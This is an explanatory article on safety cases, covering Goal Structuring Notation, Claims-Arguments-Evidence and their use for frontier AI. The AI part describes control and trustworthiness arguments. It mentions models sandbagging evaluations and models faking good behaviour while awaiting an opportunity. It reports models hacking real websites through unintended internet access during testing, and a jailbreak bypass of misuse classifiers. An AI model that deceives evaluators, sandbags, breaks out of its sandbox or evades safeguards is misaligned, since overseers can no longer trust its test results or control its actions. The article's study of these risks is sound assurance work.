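# Safety cases for AI: Goal Structuring Notation and Claims-Arguments-Evidence

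## What a safety case is and how the two notations set it out

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Companies that build or run nuclear plants, railways, military aircraft, oil platforms and medical devices write safety cases to persuade a regulator, a customer or their own management that a system may go into service. The broader term "assurance case" also covers arguments for other properties, such as security or reliability. Engineers usually set out the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), from the University of York, or Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), from the London consultancy Adelard. Since 2024, researchers have used both notations to draft safety cases for the most capable AI models.

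Tim Kelly, the York computer scientist who did much to define GSN, wrote in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003) that a safety case should present a "clear, comprehensive and defensible argument" for operating a system in a particular context, by showing that it is acceptably safe there. He explained the definition word by word. He included "acceptably" because absolute safety is unachievable, so the author has to compare the system with some notion of tolerable risk. He included "context" because almost anything is dangerous in some setting, and gave a house brick as an example. A "system" can be a set of operating procedures as well as a network of pipes. At Adelard, Bishop and Bloomfield (1995), in *The SHIP Safety Case Approach*, had instead defined a safety case as "a documented body of evidence", and required the evidence to provide a valid and convincing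 argument that the system is safe enough for its use and surroundings.

Both definitions require an argument as well as evidence, but in practice the argument is often missing. Kelly observed that a document titled "Safety Case" may not actually be one. The industrial cases Kelly reviewed often contained hundreds of pages of failure analyses but little explanation of how these related to the safety objectives, so readers had to guess at the reasoning.

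### Where the method came from

The practice goes back to the nuclear industry of the 1950s, according to *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2021). In most other British industries, regulators wrote fixed rules, and an operator who had followed the construction code could claim to be safe. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens recommended that regulators set goals and leave the methods to industry, but the change came slowly. In 1988 an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people, and later that year trains collided at Clapham in London. Both industries had safety standards, as Kelly points out, but the designers and operators had failed to show that they had considered safety systematically. The standards that followed made the operator responsible for presenting an adequate safety argument.

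Engineers then needed a way to write such arguments down, and in the 1990s two groups each developed one. At York, Wilson, Kelly and McDermid reported in *Safety Case Development* that they had to annotate and cross-reference industrial safety cases to find the argument in them, though it was often convincing once found. The University of York's *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)* records that York's researchers first tried to apply Stephen Toulmin's philosophical model of argument directly. Their industrial partners wanted to present reasoning at several levels of detail, so the researchers combined Toulmin's ideas with a software engineering technique for breaking a system's goals into smaller ones. Early users applied the result inconsistently until Kelly's 1998 doctoral thesis fixed the method, according to the same paper. Adelard's version grew out of SHIP, a European project on major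 industrial hazards, which started from the premise that all software faults are design faults, so methods for software might also work for design faults in a whole plant. Adelard developed the approach further in British nuclear research and published it as a manual, ASCAD, in 1998.

In 1958 the British philosopher Toulmin proposed a general four-part structure for arguments in science, law and everyday life. The claim is the assertion that the speaker wants others to accept. The grounds are the particular facts that support it. The warrant is the general rule that leads from those facts to the claim, and the backing is the reason to trust the rule. Suppose an engineer claims that a boiler will not burst from overpressure. The grounds are that the relief valve opened at the right pressure in every bench test. The warrant is that valves which pass bench tests also open in service, and the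 backing is the service record of that type of valve. A critic may accept every test result and still dispute the warrant, which a bare list of tests would leave unstated. Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra matched Toulmin's four parts to the two notations in *The future of goal-based assurance cases*. In CAE, evidence corresponds to the grounds, and the argument combines warrant and backing. In GSN, a goal is a claim, while strategies, sub-goals and solutions correspond more loosely to warrants and grounds.

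### Goal Structuring Notation

The reference for GSN is the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). A GSN diagram, or goal structure, has six core elements.

| Element | Shape | What the author puts in it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | "System X can tolerate single component failures" |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | The reasoning between a goal and its sub-goals | "Argument by appeal to elimination of all hazards" |
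| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence | "Fault Tree for Hazard H1" |
| Context | Rounded box | Background information, or a pointer to it | "All identified system hazards" |
| Assumption | Oval with an A | A statement left deliberately without support | "All credible hazards have been identified" |
| Justification | Oval with a J | The reason for a goal or strategy | "Domain Standard 123 permits SIL apportionment approach" |

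(SIL in the last row stands for safety integrity level, a grade of rigour that engineers assign to a safety function.)

Two kinds of arrow join the elements. SupportedBy, with a solid head, may run from a goal to another goal, to a strategy or to a solution, and from a strategy to a goal. InContextOf, with a hollow head, may run from a goal or a strategy to a context, an assumption or a justification. The core notation allows no other connections. An author therefore cannot connect a strategy directly to evidence, but must put a claim between them. Nor can an author support an assumption with evidence, because no SupportedBy arrow may start from an assumption.

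GSN also forbids loops. A goal may have several parents and several children, but no path of SupportedBy arrows may lead from a goal back to itself, because that would be circular reasoning. The same ban applies to context.

An arrow in GSN makes a strong assertion. If SupportedBy arrows run from goal G1 to goals G2 and G3, the author asserts that the truth of G2 and G3 is sufficient to establish G1, or in symbols:

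G2 ∧ G3 ⇒ G1

Adding a strategy between a goal and its subgoals doesn't change the logic. SCSC compares a strategy to the note "divide both sides by y" between two lines of algebra. The note helps the reader check the step, but the argument is in the equations. The arrows under a goal are read together, so a goal with two strategies under it needs both. By contrast, Adelard's early method, described in *A Methodology for Safety Case Development* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1998), allowed one claim to have two or more independent arguments, so that the claim could survive a flaw in one of them.

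Contexts and assumptions apply to the whole argument beneath the element they qualify, so the author need not repeat them lower down. A justification applies only to the element it is attached to. A goal must be a sentence that can be true or false, while a solution must be a noun phrase, because it only points to evidence and is not itself a claim.

Kelly's method for building a goal structure has six steps, which SCSC illustrates with an industrial press.

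1. Identify the goal. Here it is "Press is acceptably safe to operate within CCC Whatford Plant".
2. Define the basis of the goal. The author attaches contexts that point to the design of the press, its operation and the plant. "Acceptably safe" gets no definition at this stage, because the argument underneath has to give it one.
3. Identify a strategy. The press has two: one addresses all identified operating hazards, and the other shows compliance with all applicable standards and regulations.
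4. Define the basis of the strategy. The author attaches the list of hazards and the list of standards, together with any assumptions or justifications.
5. Elaborate the strategy. Three hazards give three new goals, for instance that the danger of the drive machinery trapping the operator's hands is sufficiently mitigated. Three standards give three more. For each new goal the author goes back to step 1.
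6. Identify the solution. Once a claim is basic enough to rest on evidence, the author cites the evidence. The claim that a safety cage surrounds the motor, clutch and drive belts ends, one goal further down, in an inspection report.

Authors who work from the top down often find that the evidence for a low-level claim is missing or covers only part of it. If they can't get more evidence, SCSC advises rewriting the claim to assert only what the evidence shows, then revisiting every claim above it, since the top goal may need weakening too. Experienced authors can also work upwards from existing evidence, which suits projects that ran their tests before anyone asked for a safety case.

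GSN has spread widely. York's history of the notation, written for a national assessment of research impact, reports that Adelard had licensed its ASCE software to 3,000 users by about 2013. The software can draw both notations, but most users drew GSN. Adelard also told York that 75% of British military aircraft had a GSN-based safety case. These figures come from GSN's inventors and a company that sells tools for it, and they measure uptake rather than any effect on safety.

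### Claims-Arguments-Evidence

A safety case in CAE consists of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that a reader can assess as true or false; Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* gives "Unit testing is complete" as an example. Evidence is the test result, analysis or record at the bottom of the structure, and an argument connects evidence or lower-level claims to the claim above. Bishop and colleagues distinguish three types of argument. A deterministic argument applies fixed rules to reach a true-or-false answer, as a formal proof does. A probabilistic argument uses statistics to reach a number, such as a failure rate. A qualitative argument relies on something only indirectly linked to safety, such as staff experience or compliance with a quality standard. Other things being equal, Bishop and colleagues prefer deterministic arguments, then probabilistic ones,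 then qualitative ones.

This left authors a great deal of freedom in how to get from one claim to the next. Bloomfield and Netkachova (2014), in *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases*, examined the structure of real cases and derived from them a small set of standard steps. There are five of these blocks in Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, a summary of a stricter form of CAE:

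- Decomposition splits a claim into claims about parts, such as components, hazards or modes of operation.
- Substitution moves from a claim about one thing to a claim about something equivalent, for example from a model of a system to the system itself.
- Concretion makes a vague claim precise. "The shutdown system is reliable" might become "the shutdown system fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000".
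- Calculation works out one value from others, as when the response times of the components give the response time of the whole.
- Evidence incorporation connects a claim directly to evidence.

As well as sub-claims, a block usually has a side-claim, which states the condition under which the step holds. It might say that the list of components is complete, or that a property of every part is also a property of the whole. The second condition can easily fail, because two parts that are each harmless may be dangerous in combination. Bloomfield and Rushby ask that the sub-claims and the side-claim together deductively entail the parent claim, so that nobody can consistently accept them all and reject the parent. If an author cannot achieve this, they should label the step as inductive, meaning that its premises make the conclusion likely but do not guarantee it, and take extra care with it.

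They also divide the use of evidence into two steps, because people tend to confuse what a test found with what it means. At the bottom, an evidence incorporation block supports a "measured claim", such as that testing reached a certain level of program coverage and found no faults. Above it, a substitution block connects the measured claim to a useful one, such as that the program contains no unreachable code. A reviewer can then accept the measurement but question the interpretation.

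### The same argument in both notations

A simplified version of the press example has only two hazards. The plunger could trap the operator's hands (H1), and so could the drive machinery (H2). For each hazard, an engineer has done a fault-tree analysis, which works backwards from the unwanted event to the combinations of failures that could cause it and estimates how often those combinations will occur.

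In GSN, the top goal G1 is "The system is acceptably safe", and its contexts identify the press and the plant. A SupportedBy arrow runs from G1 to a strategy S1, "Argument over each hazard", whose context is the tolerable frequency for a hazard. Arrows run from S1 to two goals, G2 ("H1 occurs less often than the limit") and G3 ("H2 occurs less often than the limit"). Each of these two goals ends in its own solution, which cites the fault tree for that hazard.

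The CAE version starts from the same top claim. A concretion block makes it precise by replacing it with "every hazard of the system occurs less often than the limit". This block needs a side-claim that the limit is strict enough, since two hazards that each fall just below it may add up to an intolerable total. A decomposition block then splits the precise claim into one sub-claim for H1 and one for H2. A substitution block under each sub-claim replaces it with the measured claim that the fault tree gives a frequency below the limit, with a side-claim that the tree matches the press as built. An evidence incorporation block connects the measured claim to the analysis.

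The decomposition has a gap. The parent claim is that every hazard of the press occurs less often than the limit, but the two sub-claims cover only H1 and H2. They entail the parent claim if H1 and H2 are the only hazards. If there is a third, such as an electrical fault that fires the press during maintenance, the press may be unsafe even if both fault trees are correct.

So the argument also needs the statement "all credible hazards have been identified". SCSC uses that sentence as an example of an assumption, attached to a strategy that argues by eliminating all hazards. The standard defines an assumption as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement", and its rules on arrows don't allow evidence to be placed beneath one. A GSN diagram can therefore be complete and correct even when the argument depends as much on one unsupported assumption, drawn as a small oval, as on both fault trees.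 The author may even leave the assumption out. SCSC's press argument addresses "all identified operating hazards" and includes no assumption that the list is complete, although the accompanying text tells authors to record any significant assumption.

In CAE the same statement is the side-claim of the decomposition block. It is a claim like any other, so the author has to support it, perhaps with the records of a structured search for hazards and an independent review of that search. Bloomfield and Rushby do let an author mark a claim as an assumption and give no support for it, but the author still has to write the side-claim down to complete the block, and then has to choose to leave it unsupported.

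A GSN author can reach the same result by making the statement a goal. G4, "All credible hazards have been identified", goes under S1 beside G2 and G3, and the author develops it down to evidence. The three goals together must then suffice for G1. Early work at York took a similar view. In 1995 Wilson and colleagues wrote that an author whose strategy rests on assumptions must show that they can validly be made. Both notations can express the same argument here, but they differ in what a hurried author can leave unsupported. GSN has since gained extensions for recording doubts and counter-arguments.

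### Patterns and templates

Similar arguments about hazards recur across projects, and engineers have long copied them from old safety cases into new ones. In *Safety Case Patterns*, Kelly and McDermid warned that this is risky because the new system may not satisfy the old argument's assumptions, and because nobody can trace where a faulty argument has been reused. They proposed using patterns instead. A pattern is a reusable fragment of a goal structure, with placeholders such as {System X}, symbols for optional or repeated branches, and a written account of its purpose and when it does and does not apply.

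In one of their patterns, the safety case's author argues that a system is safe because each of its safety-related functions is safe. The author must also argue either that the functions do not interact or that their interactions are harmless. This condition, which would be a side-claim in CAE, appears in the GSN diagram as a pair of alternative goals, so everyone who uses the pattern has to address it. A longer pattern covers the British principle that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable. It sorts hazards into intolerable, tolerable and negligible. For each tolerable hazard, the author must show that it comes with some benefit, that the company has taken measures to reduce the risk, and that the cost of reducing it further would be disproportionate.

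In the GSN standard, a template is a special case of a pattern. It consists of a fully developed argument and a table of data to fill its placeholders, so engineers don't have to redraw the same branch for each requirement when only the test results differ. CAE also has templates, and Bloomfield and Rushby would like standards bodies to publish ready-made arguments, ideally certified in advance, instead of guidelines. Habli and colleagues found very little reported reuse of patterns, particularly between organisations, and attributed this mainly to how few people publish their experience. It is therefore hard to tell how often engineers reuse patterns or templates.

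An author can fill in every placeholder of a sound pattern, follow every rule about arrows and still argue for something false. SCSC writes in the standard, "The use of GSN itself does not establish the truth of that argument," and leaves the reader to decide whether the support for the top goal is adequate.

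## How safety cases were adapted to frontier AI

By early 2024, developers were testing their most capable models, often called frontier AI, for dangerous abilities. Researchers and a proposed Californian law had called on them to show that their models were safe, but had not specified what would be enough to show this. In March 2024, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues proposed in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* that developers write safety cases, and outlined one in GSN.

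Their definition is narrower than the one engineers use. The developer has to argue that the chance of a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage, stays below a threshold during a fixed period of deployment. They give 0.1% as an example threshold. The argument takes six steps.

1. Define the whole deployed system and the decision at hand. The system includes every copy of the model, the ordinary software around it and the people who run it, such as contractors who review flagged outputs.
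2. Specify the unacceptable outcomes. "The system won't cause a catastrophe" becomes a set of concrete claims, for instance that nobody will use it to develop weapons of mass destruction.
3. Justify the assumptions about the setting, for instance that thieves can't steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).
4. Divide the system into subsystems, such as one AI agent together with the classifier that monitors its outputs.
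5. Assess whether any subsystem could cause an unacceptable outcome by itself.
6. Assess whether subsystems could cause one by interacting.

Clymer and colleagues want the developer to argue for the statements in step 3, so in GSN these are goals, not assumptions. Step 6 resembles the York pattern for interacting functions, but it is a much larger task because a developer may run millions of copies of a model at once.

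### Four kinds of argument

For steps 5 and 6 the developer needs reasons to believe that the AI will not cause the harm, and Clymer and colleagues sort these into four kinds. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the AI could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. It has six premises:

- A red team, a group that plays the attacker, has identified strategies that users or the AI itself could pursue to cause the harm.
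- The red team has designed proxy tasks, which are safe to run and which any system able to carry out those strategies could do.
- The AI fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, meaning further training, for example on records of people performing them.
- Fine-tuning reliably brings out the AI's abilities on these tasks.
- The AI will still be unable to do the tasks later in the deployment, even if it learns or somebody modifies it.
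- The red team is good enough at finding strategies, compared with real attackers and with the AI.

Only the failure on the proxy tasks is a test result. The other premises concern whether the test is valid, and some are hard to support. Clymer and colleagues wrote that the assumptions behind fine-tuning as a test of ability were not well understood. They also expected red teams to miss strategies, especially ones that depend on future "scaffolding", the software built around a model to get more out of it. To compensate, they propose a margin of safety, in which the developer also tests easier versions of each task to show that the model is far from managing the dangerous one.

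A control argument has the same form, but its claim is that the AI cannot cause the harm while the developer's safeguards are in place.

In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the AI could cause the harm and claims that it reliably will not. The developer must show, through reliable tests in a wide variety of circumstances, that the AI has some property that rules out the harm, such as following the developer's rules, and must also show that the AI will keep that property once it is deployed. It might not, because users collectively may spend far more effort on misusing a model than the testers did, and inputs too rare to turn up in a test may turn up in use. Clymer and colleagues suggested two ways to address this. A developer could argue that only an AI that was faking good behaviour while waiting for an opportunity would cause a catastrophe, and then show that this AI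 is not doing so. Or the developer could argue that the AI internally represents whether an action is harmful, and find a way to read that representation. They thought that either approach would probably need fundamental research advances.

A deference argument relies on AI advisers that assert that another AI is safe. Its premises are that the advisers can judge safety at least as reliably as human decision-makers, and that they consistently give their best judgement. The developer must therefore already have a trustworthiness argument for the advisers.

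Clymer and colleagues rated sixteen example arguments for practicality, maximum strength and scalability. Capability tests, which inability arguments rely on, score well on practicality and strength. An argument rated "strong" for maximum strength could bring the risk below an acceptable level on its own. Capability tests score "weak" on scalability, because even a "moderate" rating requires an argument to work for AI that automates at least half of all cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, in one of the ten largest economies. Such an AI would probably have some of the dangerous abilities in question, so its developer could no longer claim that it lacked them. None of the sixteen arguments has full marks on all three scales. The ratings are the researchers' own estimates, but the reasoning about capability tests doesn't depend on the exact grades. The researchers predicted that developers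 would start with inability arguments and move on to the other kinds as AI became more powerful.

That October, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) described a safety case as having four components: objectives that define "safe enough", an argument that the system meets them, evidence for the argument, and the scope within which it holds. The paper also distinguished safety cases from the safety frameworks that AI companies had begun to publish. A framework is a company-wide policy that typically sets capability thresholds and lists the safeguards the company will add for models that exceed them. A safety case requires more than showing that a model complies with the framework, because the developer must also argue that a model below the thresholds is safe enough.

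Buhl and colleagues' sample objective is to keep the yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 or more people below one in ten million. For a one-year deployment, this is 10,000 times stricter than the 0.1% example, which concerns a disaster of roughly similar size. Both numbers are only illustrations. The next paper avoided numerical objectives, arguing that nobody could yet reliably evaluate a frontier model against one.

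### A template for cyber risk

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works out one inability argument in full, concluding that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk because it lacks the necessary abilities. The researchers came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and the UK government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. The paper uses CAE and labels claims C, evidence E, and defeaters (reasons the argument might fail) D. Labels for side-claims end in x.

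The top claim is that the model poses no unacceptable risk. It splits into claims about separate risk domains, such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The cyberattack claim splits into one claim about conventional attacks (C2.1), whose techniques people already understand and observe, and another about novel attacks (C2.2).

Goemans and colleagues then split conventional attacks into risk models, each of which combines an actor, a method and a target. In the one they work through, a "technical non-expert" uses the AI to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. This person might be a data analyst with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The claim (C3.1) is that the AI cannot raise them to the level of the next actor, a "cybersecurity apprentice" with one to three years of professional experience. They recommend that developers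 test at least the "easiest" risk models, because an AI that can't enable the least sophisticated attacks probably can't enable harder ones either. That seems to assume that whatever helps professionals also helps beginners. An AI that only experts knew how to steer could speed up a skilled team without helping the data analyst.

Testing C3.1 on real infrastructure would be dangerous, so evaluators use proxy tasks instead. These are two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, one for finding vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them, in which the solver must recover a hidden string from a target system. To set the pass marks, evaluators must know how non-experts and apprentices would score without the AI. Experiments are the best way to find out, though volunteers in a study may not try as hard as real attackers.

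The developer next chooses the test settings. The AI may work alone, with hints from an evaluator, or as an assistant to people attempting the tasks. In each setting, the claim that the AI can't do the task becomes a claim that it scored below the pass mark, which the test results support. A low score may also mean that the evaluators didn't try hard enough to elicit the capability, or that the model was sandbagging, so the developer has to rule out both. The evidence might include records of the elicitation effort, independent review of the transcripts and the results of fine-tuning.

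Goemans and colleagues say that they rely mainly on two of the standard CAE blocks, decomposition and substitution. The whole branch looks like this:

| Step | Block | Side-claim | Support for the side-claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| All risk to risk domains | Decomposition | C1.x: the list is complete and the total risk is acceptable | Outside assessments, hazard analyses |
| Cyber risk to conventional and novel attacks | Decomposition | C2.x: together these cover every attack | None |
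| Conventional attacks to risk models | Decomposition | C3.x: the choice of risk models is right | Outside experts' risk modelling or validation |
| Risk model to proxy tasks | Substitution | C4.x: the tasks and pass marks are adequate | The next step down |
| Adequate proxy tasks to adequate tasks and adequate pass marks | Decomposition | C5.x: nothing else about the proxy tasks matters | None |
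| Proxy tasks to test settings | Decomposition | C6.x: the settings suit the risk model | Expert input |
| Test setting to test result | Substitution | C7.x: the test brought out the model's abilities | The next step down |
| Full elicitation to enough effort and no sandbagging | Decomposition | C8.x: a test can miss abilities in no other way | None |

Three side-claims, C2.x, C5.x and C8.x, are bare assumptions. Conventional and novel attacks aren't opposites as Goemans and colleagues define them, although they consider C2.x logically true on that basis. They define conventional attacks as using techniques that are "well-understood and currently observed", and novel attacks as using AI for "currently unknown methods of attack". An attack that researchers have described but nobody has carried out fits neither definition.

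C5.x also looks doubtful, because one of the paper's own defeaters is that separate scores may not add up to an attacker's real ability. Choosing tasks and pass marks does not settle how to combine the scores. For C8.x, Goemans and colleagues count elicitation as insufficient only if it falls short of what the attacker could foreseeably manage. If somebody invents a much better scaffold a year after release, the test will have missed an ability even though the evaluators met that standard and the model did not sandbag. The paper recommends cautious pass marks to allow for such improvements. A developer using the template could replace the current assumption with a claim based on that advice, and support it.

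### The claim about novel attacks

The branch for novel attacks has no proxy tasks, because nobody can write a test for an attack they haven't thought of. Goemans and colleagues instead support claim C2.2 with three items of evidence about what happens after release. The developer monitors the model's use and the wider threat landscape (E2.1), has a protocol for revising the safety case when new risks appear (E2.2), and has an emergency protocol for taking the model offline quickly (E2.3).

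Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), safety researchers at York, object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that this branch misuses safety case notation because evidence supports C2.2 directly, with no argument between them. As an objection to how the diagram is drawn, this is weak, because GSN and CAE both let an author connect a claim directly to evidence, and every branch has to end that way somewhere.

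It is right as a point about reasoning. The evidence suggests that the developer would notice a novel attack and respond to it, whereas C2.2 is the claim that the model poses no risk of one, so a reader can accept all three items of evidence and still reject the claim. The missing step is something like "the developer will detect any novel attack and stop it before the harm becomes unacceptable". This splits into a claim about detection and a claim about response, with the side-claim that both together take less time than the attack. The paper's two defeaters bear on these claims. Harm may come faster than the developer can react, particularly if the weights are public and anyone can run a copy (D2.1), and a company has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw its product (D2.2). Goemans and colleagues leave the answers to whoever writes the full safety case.

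A recent case at the AI company Anthropic gives some reason to doubt the detection half. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Risk Report* that its models had unintended open access to the internet 141,006 times during an evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company found out only in a later review, begun after similar trouble at OpenAI. This happened in testing, where developers can see far more than they can of attacks in the outside world.

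### What companies publish now

The idea spread quickly after 2024. According to Feakins and colleagues, Anthropic and Google DeepMind both included safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK institute made them a research programme. Two international documents, the *International AI Safety Report* and the *Singapore Consensus*, took their definitions of a safety case from Clymer and colleagues and from Buhl and colleagues.

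Anthropic has since published arguments that come close to full safety cases, though not for cyber risk. In 2025 it released a pilot report on sabotage by its own models, along with two reviews. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) presents its argument about misaligned models as eight numbered claims, several with sub-claims, and a list of limitations. Claim 7, "Threat modeling is sufficient", is a completeness condition like C2.x, but the report argues for it in a separate section. Because the claims are numbered, Mowshowitz could name this one as unconvincing, replying that dealing with eight listed pathways to disaster doesn't rule out the unlisted ones. The press argument had the same gap.

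Outside review has found larger problems. In May 2026 the independent evaluator METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic report's argument about the risk of AI automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) finds that the report does not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the argument drew on a survey about the model's use, which provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. When Mowshowitz wrote about the August report that month, the trust that can request an outside review of it had not done so.

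The August report's core threat models do not include cyberattacks, an omission that Mowshowitz called odd. The system card for Anthropic's November models, which sets out their test results, also covers cyber separately from the evaluations that Anthropic's safety framework requires, as the contents list in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows. Readers therefore have to piece together Anthropic's argument about cyber from launch announcements and system cards, even though cyber is the domain with the most detailed public template.

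That argument no longer rests on inability. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it wrote that models of this class "pose a substantial risk of uplift to malicious actors", which is nearly the opposite of C3.1. By September, Anthropic said their successors had the strongest cyber capabilities of any model it had released. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that the November version rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities. Published flaws are easier to find than unknown ones, but a Mozilla engineer also said that the November version roughly doubled its predecessor's discovery metrics in scans of the Firefox browser.

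Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), safeguards against cyber and biological misuse allow the company to offer Fable to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. In Buhl and colleagues' terms, one model has two scopes, and each needs its own argument. The argument for Fable depends on the safeguards, while the argument for Mythos depends mainly on claims about who the users are, the kind that Clymer and colleagues put in step 3.

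Fable's safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that detect risky requests and pass them to a less capable model. A developer making a safety case for this design would have to argue that the classifiers catch the dangerous requests and that the less capable model's answers are acceptable. Anthropic reported in June that an outside bug bounty had tested the classifiers for over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting past them. The UK institute had made progress towards one in a brief trial. Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks entirely, and aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them at scale.

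Within a month, a bypass had been reported, the US had imposed export controls, and Anthropic had suspended both models. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported their return on 1 July with a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The bypass illustrates the difficulty Clymer and colleagues foresaw when they asked whether a red team could compete with real users. A thousand hours of testing without a successful bypass is evidence of how hard the testers tried, but weaker evidence of what a much larger number of users will find.

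The safeguards have since changed again. Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cyber requests in early testing than Fable 5.1, and that Anthropic considers the new safeguards as robust as the old. Both can be true if most of the requests that are no longer blocked were harmless. A count of blocks can't show whether they were, so the developer would also need to claim that the new classifiers still stop the attacks the old ones stopped, and support that claim with separate tests.

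## How an argument is challenged and how much confidence it earns

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, which Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, called "a lamentable job from start to finish" in 2009. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) quotes the main findings that the safety case was full of errors, missed the key dangers, and was essentially a paperwork exercise. Haddon-Cave wanted safety case authors to manage risk instead of assuming safety.

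Haddon-Cave also concluded that the aircraft would have survived if its safety case had been prepared with proper skill and care, which is a criticism of that one safety case. The MIT Energy Initiative's *risk management in the oil and gas industry* gives a harsher account, in which the review named the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident and blamed it for a "culture of paper safety".

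Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is the best-known critic of the method. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) examines safety cases as a tool of regulation, and Hawkins draws three objections from her work. The main one is confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and tend to ignore evidence that it isn't. The bias gets worse when a team writes the safety case after finishing the design, because the argument can no longer change the design and everyone wants approval. If the goal is only to produce a document, nobody may use it afterwards. Hawkins, who works at York, where GSN began, accepts all three as real faults of current practice.

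Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had "experienced much higher accident rates". Peter Wilkinson replied in a review with the same title as Leveson's paper, *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, that the claim had no source and that North Sea data did not support it. Wilkinson was not a neutral party, because he had helped to develop Britain's offshore regime as a regulator. His data start in the late 1990s, several years after the regime began, so they can't show whether accidents rose or fell when it was introduced. He agreed with Leveson that there were few rigorous studies and that confirmation bias was a serious problem. He wrote that this was why British and Australian regulators put so much effort into challenging what companies submit.

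In 2020 Habli and colleagues, also at York, conceded that the evidence for the value of safety cases was poor. The main study of their effectiveness relied on published literature and interviews with practitioners. Researchers have not tested most other safety activities either, so Habli and colleagues would rather ask whether safety cases work better than alternatives such as detailed prescriptive standards. They point out that a safety case always has some effect, because it costs money that a company could have spent on other safety work.

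### Recording doubts in the argument

Hawkins thinks the existing notations are good enough and that authors should use them differently. GSN already lets an author separate the risk argument, which covers the causes of each hazard, from confidence arguments, which give reasons to trust it. In the press example from the first section, the fault tree for trapped hands belongs to the risk argument, while the competence of the engineer who drew it belongs to a confidence argument. Where the fault tree supports its goal, the author adds a marker called an assurance claim point, which refers the reader to the confidence argument. Authors who mix the two tend to write long, rambling arguments in which a missing hazard is hard to notice.

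GSN also has notation for counter-arguments. A rebuttal challenges a claim directly. If the press has trapped somebody's hand twice this year, the claim that this hardly ever happens is probably false. An undercutting challenge applies to the link between a claim and its support. If the fault tree describes an older model of the press, the claim may still be true, but the tree no longer supports it. Hawkins asks authors to look for both kinds of challenge after drawing each level of the argument, before they draw the next.

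In a GSN diagram, a challenge is a special arrow that can point to an element or to another arrow, and a large X marks a refuted goal. What the refutation does to the goals higher up is a matter for expert judgement, as Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, note. Assurance 2.0, the stricter form of CAE, has fixed rules for this:

1. Anyone who suspects a problem attaches a doubt to the part of the argument in question. "I think there is something wrong here" is enough.
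2. The author investigates, and sharpens the doubt into a defeater that makes a specific counter-claim.
3. The author builds a small argument for or against the defeater.
4. If the defeater is false, the original argument stands, and the author can keep the exchange for later reviewers with the same worry. If it is true, the author must change the argument or the system, or accept the problem openly as a residual risk.

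Until this process is finished, the challenged claim counts as "unsupported", and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the top of the case. A single open defeater therefore keeps a safety case incomplete.

Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate the rules with an electric light. An electrician argues that the light works because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are all in order, with a side-claim that nothing else matters. The defeater for this side-claim is that all three may work today and fail next month. The electrician answers that the bulb is a long-lasting LED. This addresses the doubt about the bulb but not about the switch or the wiring, so the top claim stays unsupported until the argument also covers future failures.

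Some engineers build the whole case out of defeaters, a method called eliminative argumentation. They start from the claim that the system is unsafe and try to refute every reason why that might be true. This makes people think about failure, but it depends on a complete list of reasons, just as the press argument depends on a complete list of hazards.

The demand that each step be deductive, or carry a flag if it isn't, also serves to expose doubts. Suppose that the sub-claims S and the side-claim W make the parent claim C likely but do not guarantee it. Then there must be some missing claim M that would complete the step:

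W ∧ M ∧ S ⇒ C

In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) prefer that a safety case's author add a defeater, or a claim that reads "something missing here", rather than simply label an argument step inductive. Either addition shows where the gap is, and somebody then has to address it.

Safety cases allow residual risks because no designer can rule out everything. For example, a system that tolerates two faults may one day have three. The safety case's author must estimate how likely this is and how bad the result would be, and record the decision to accept the risk.

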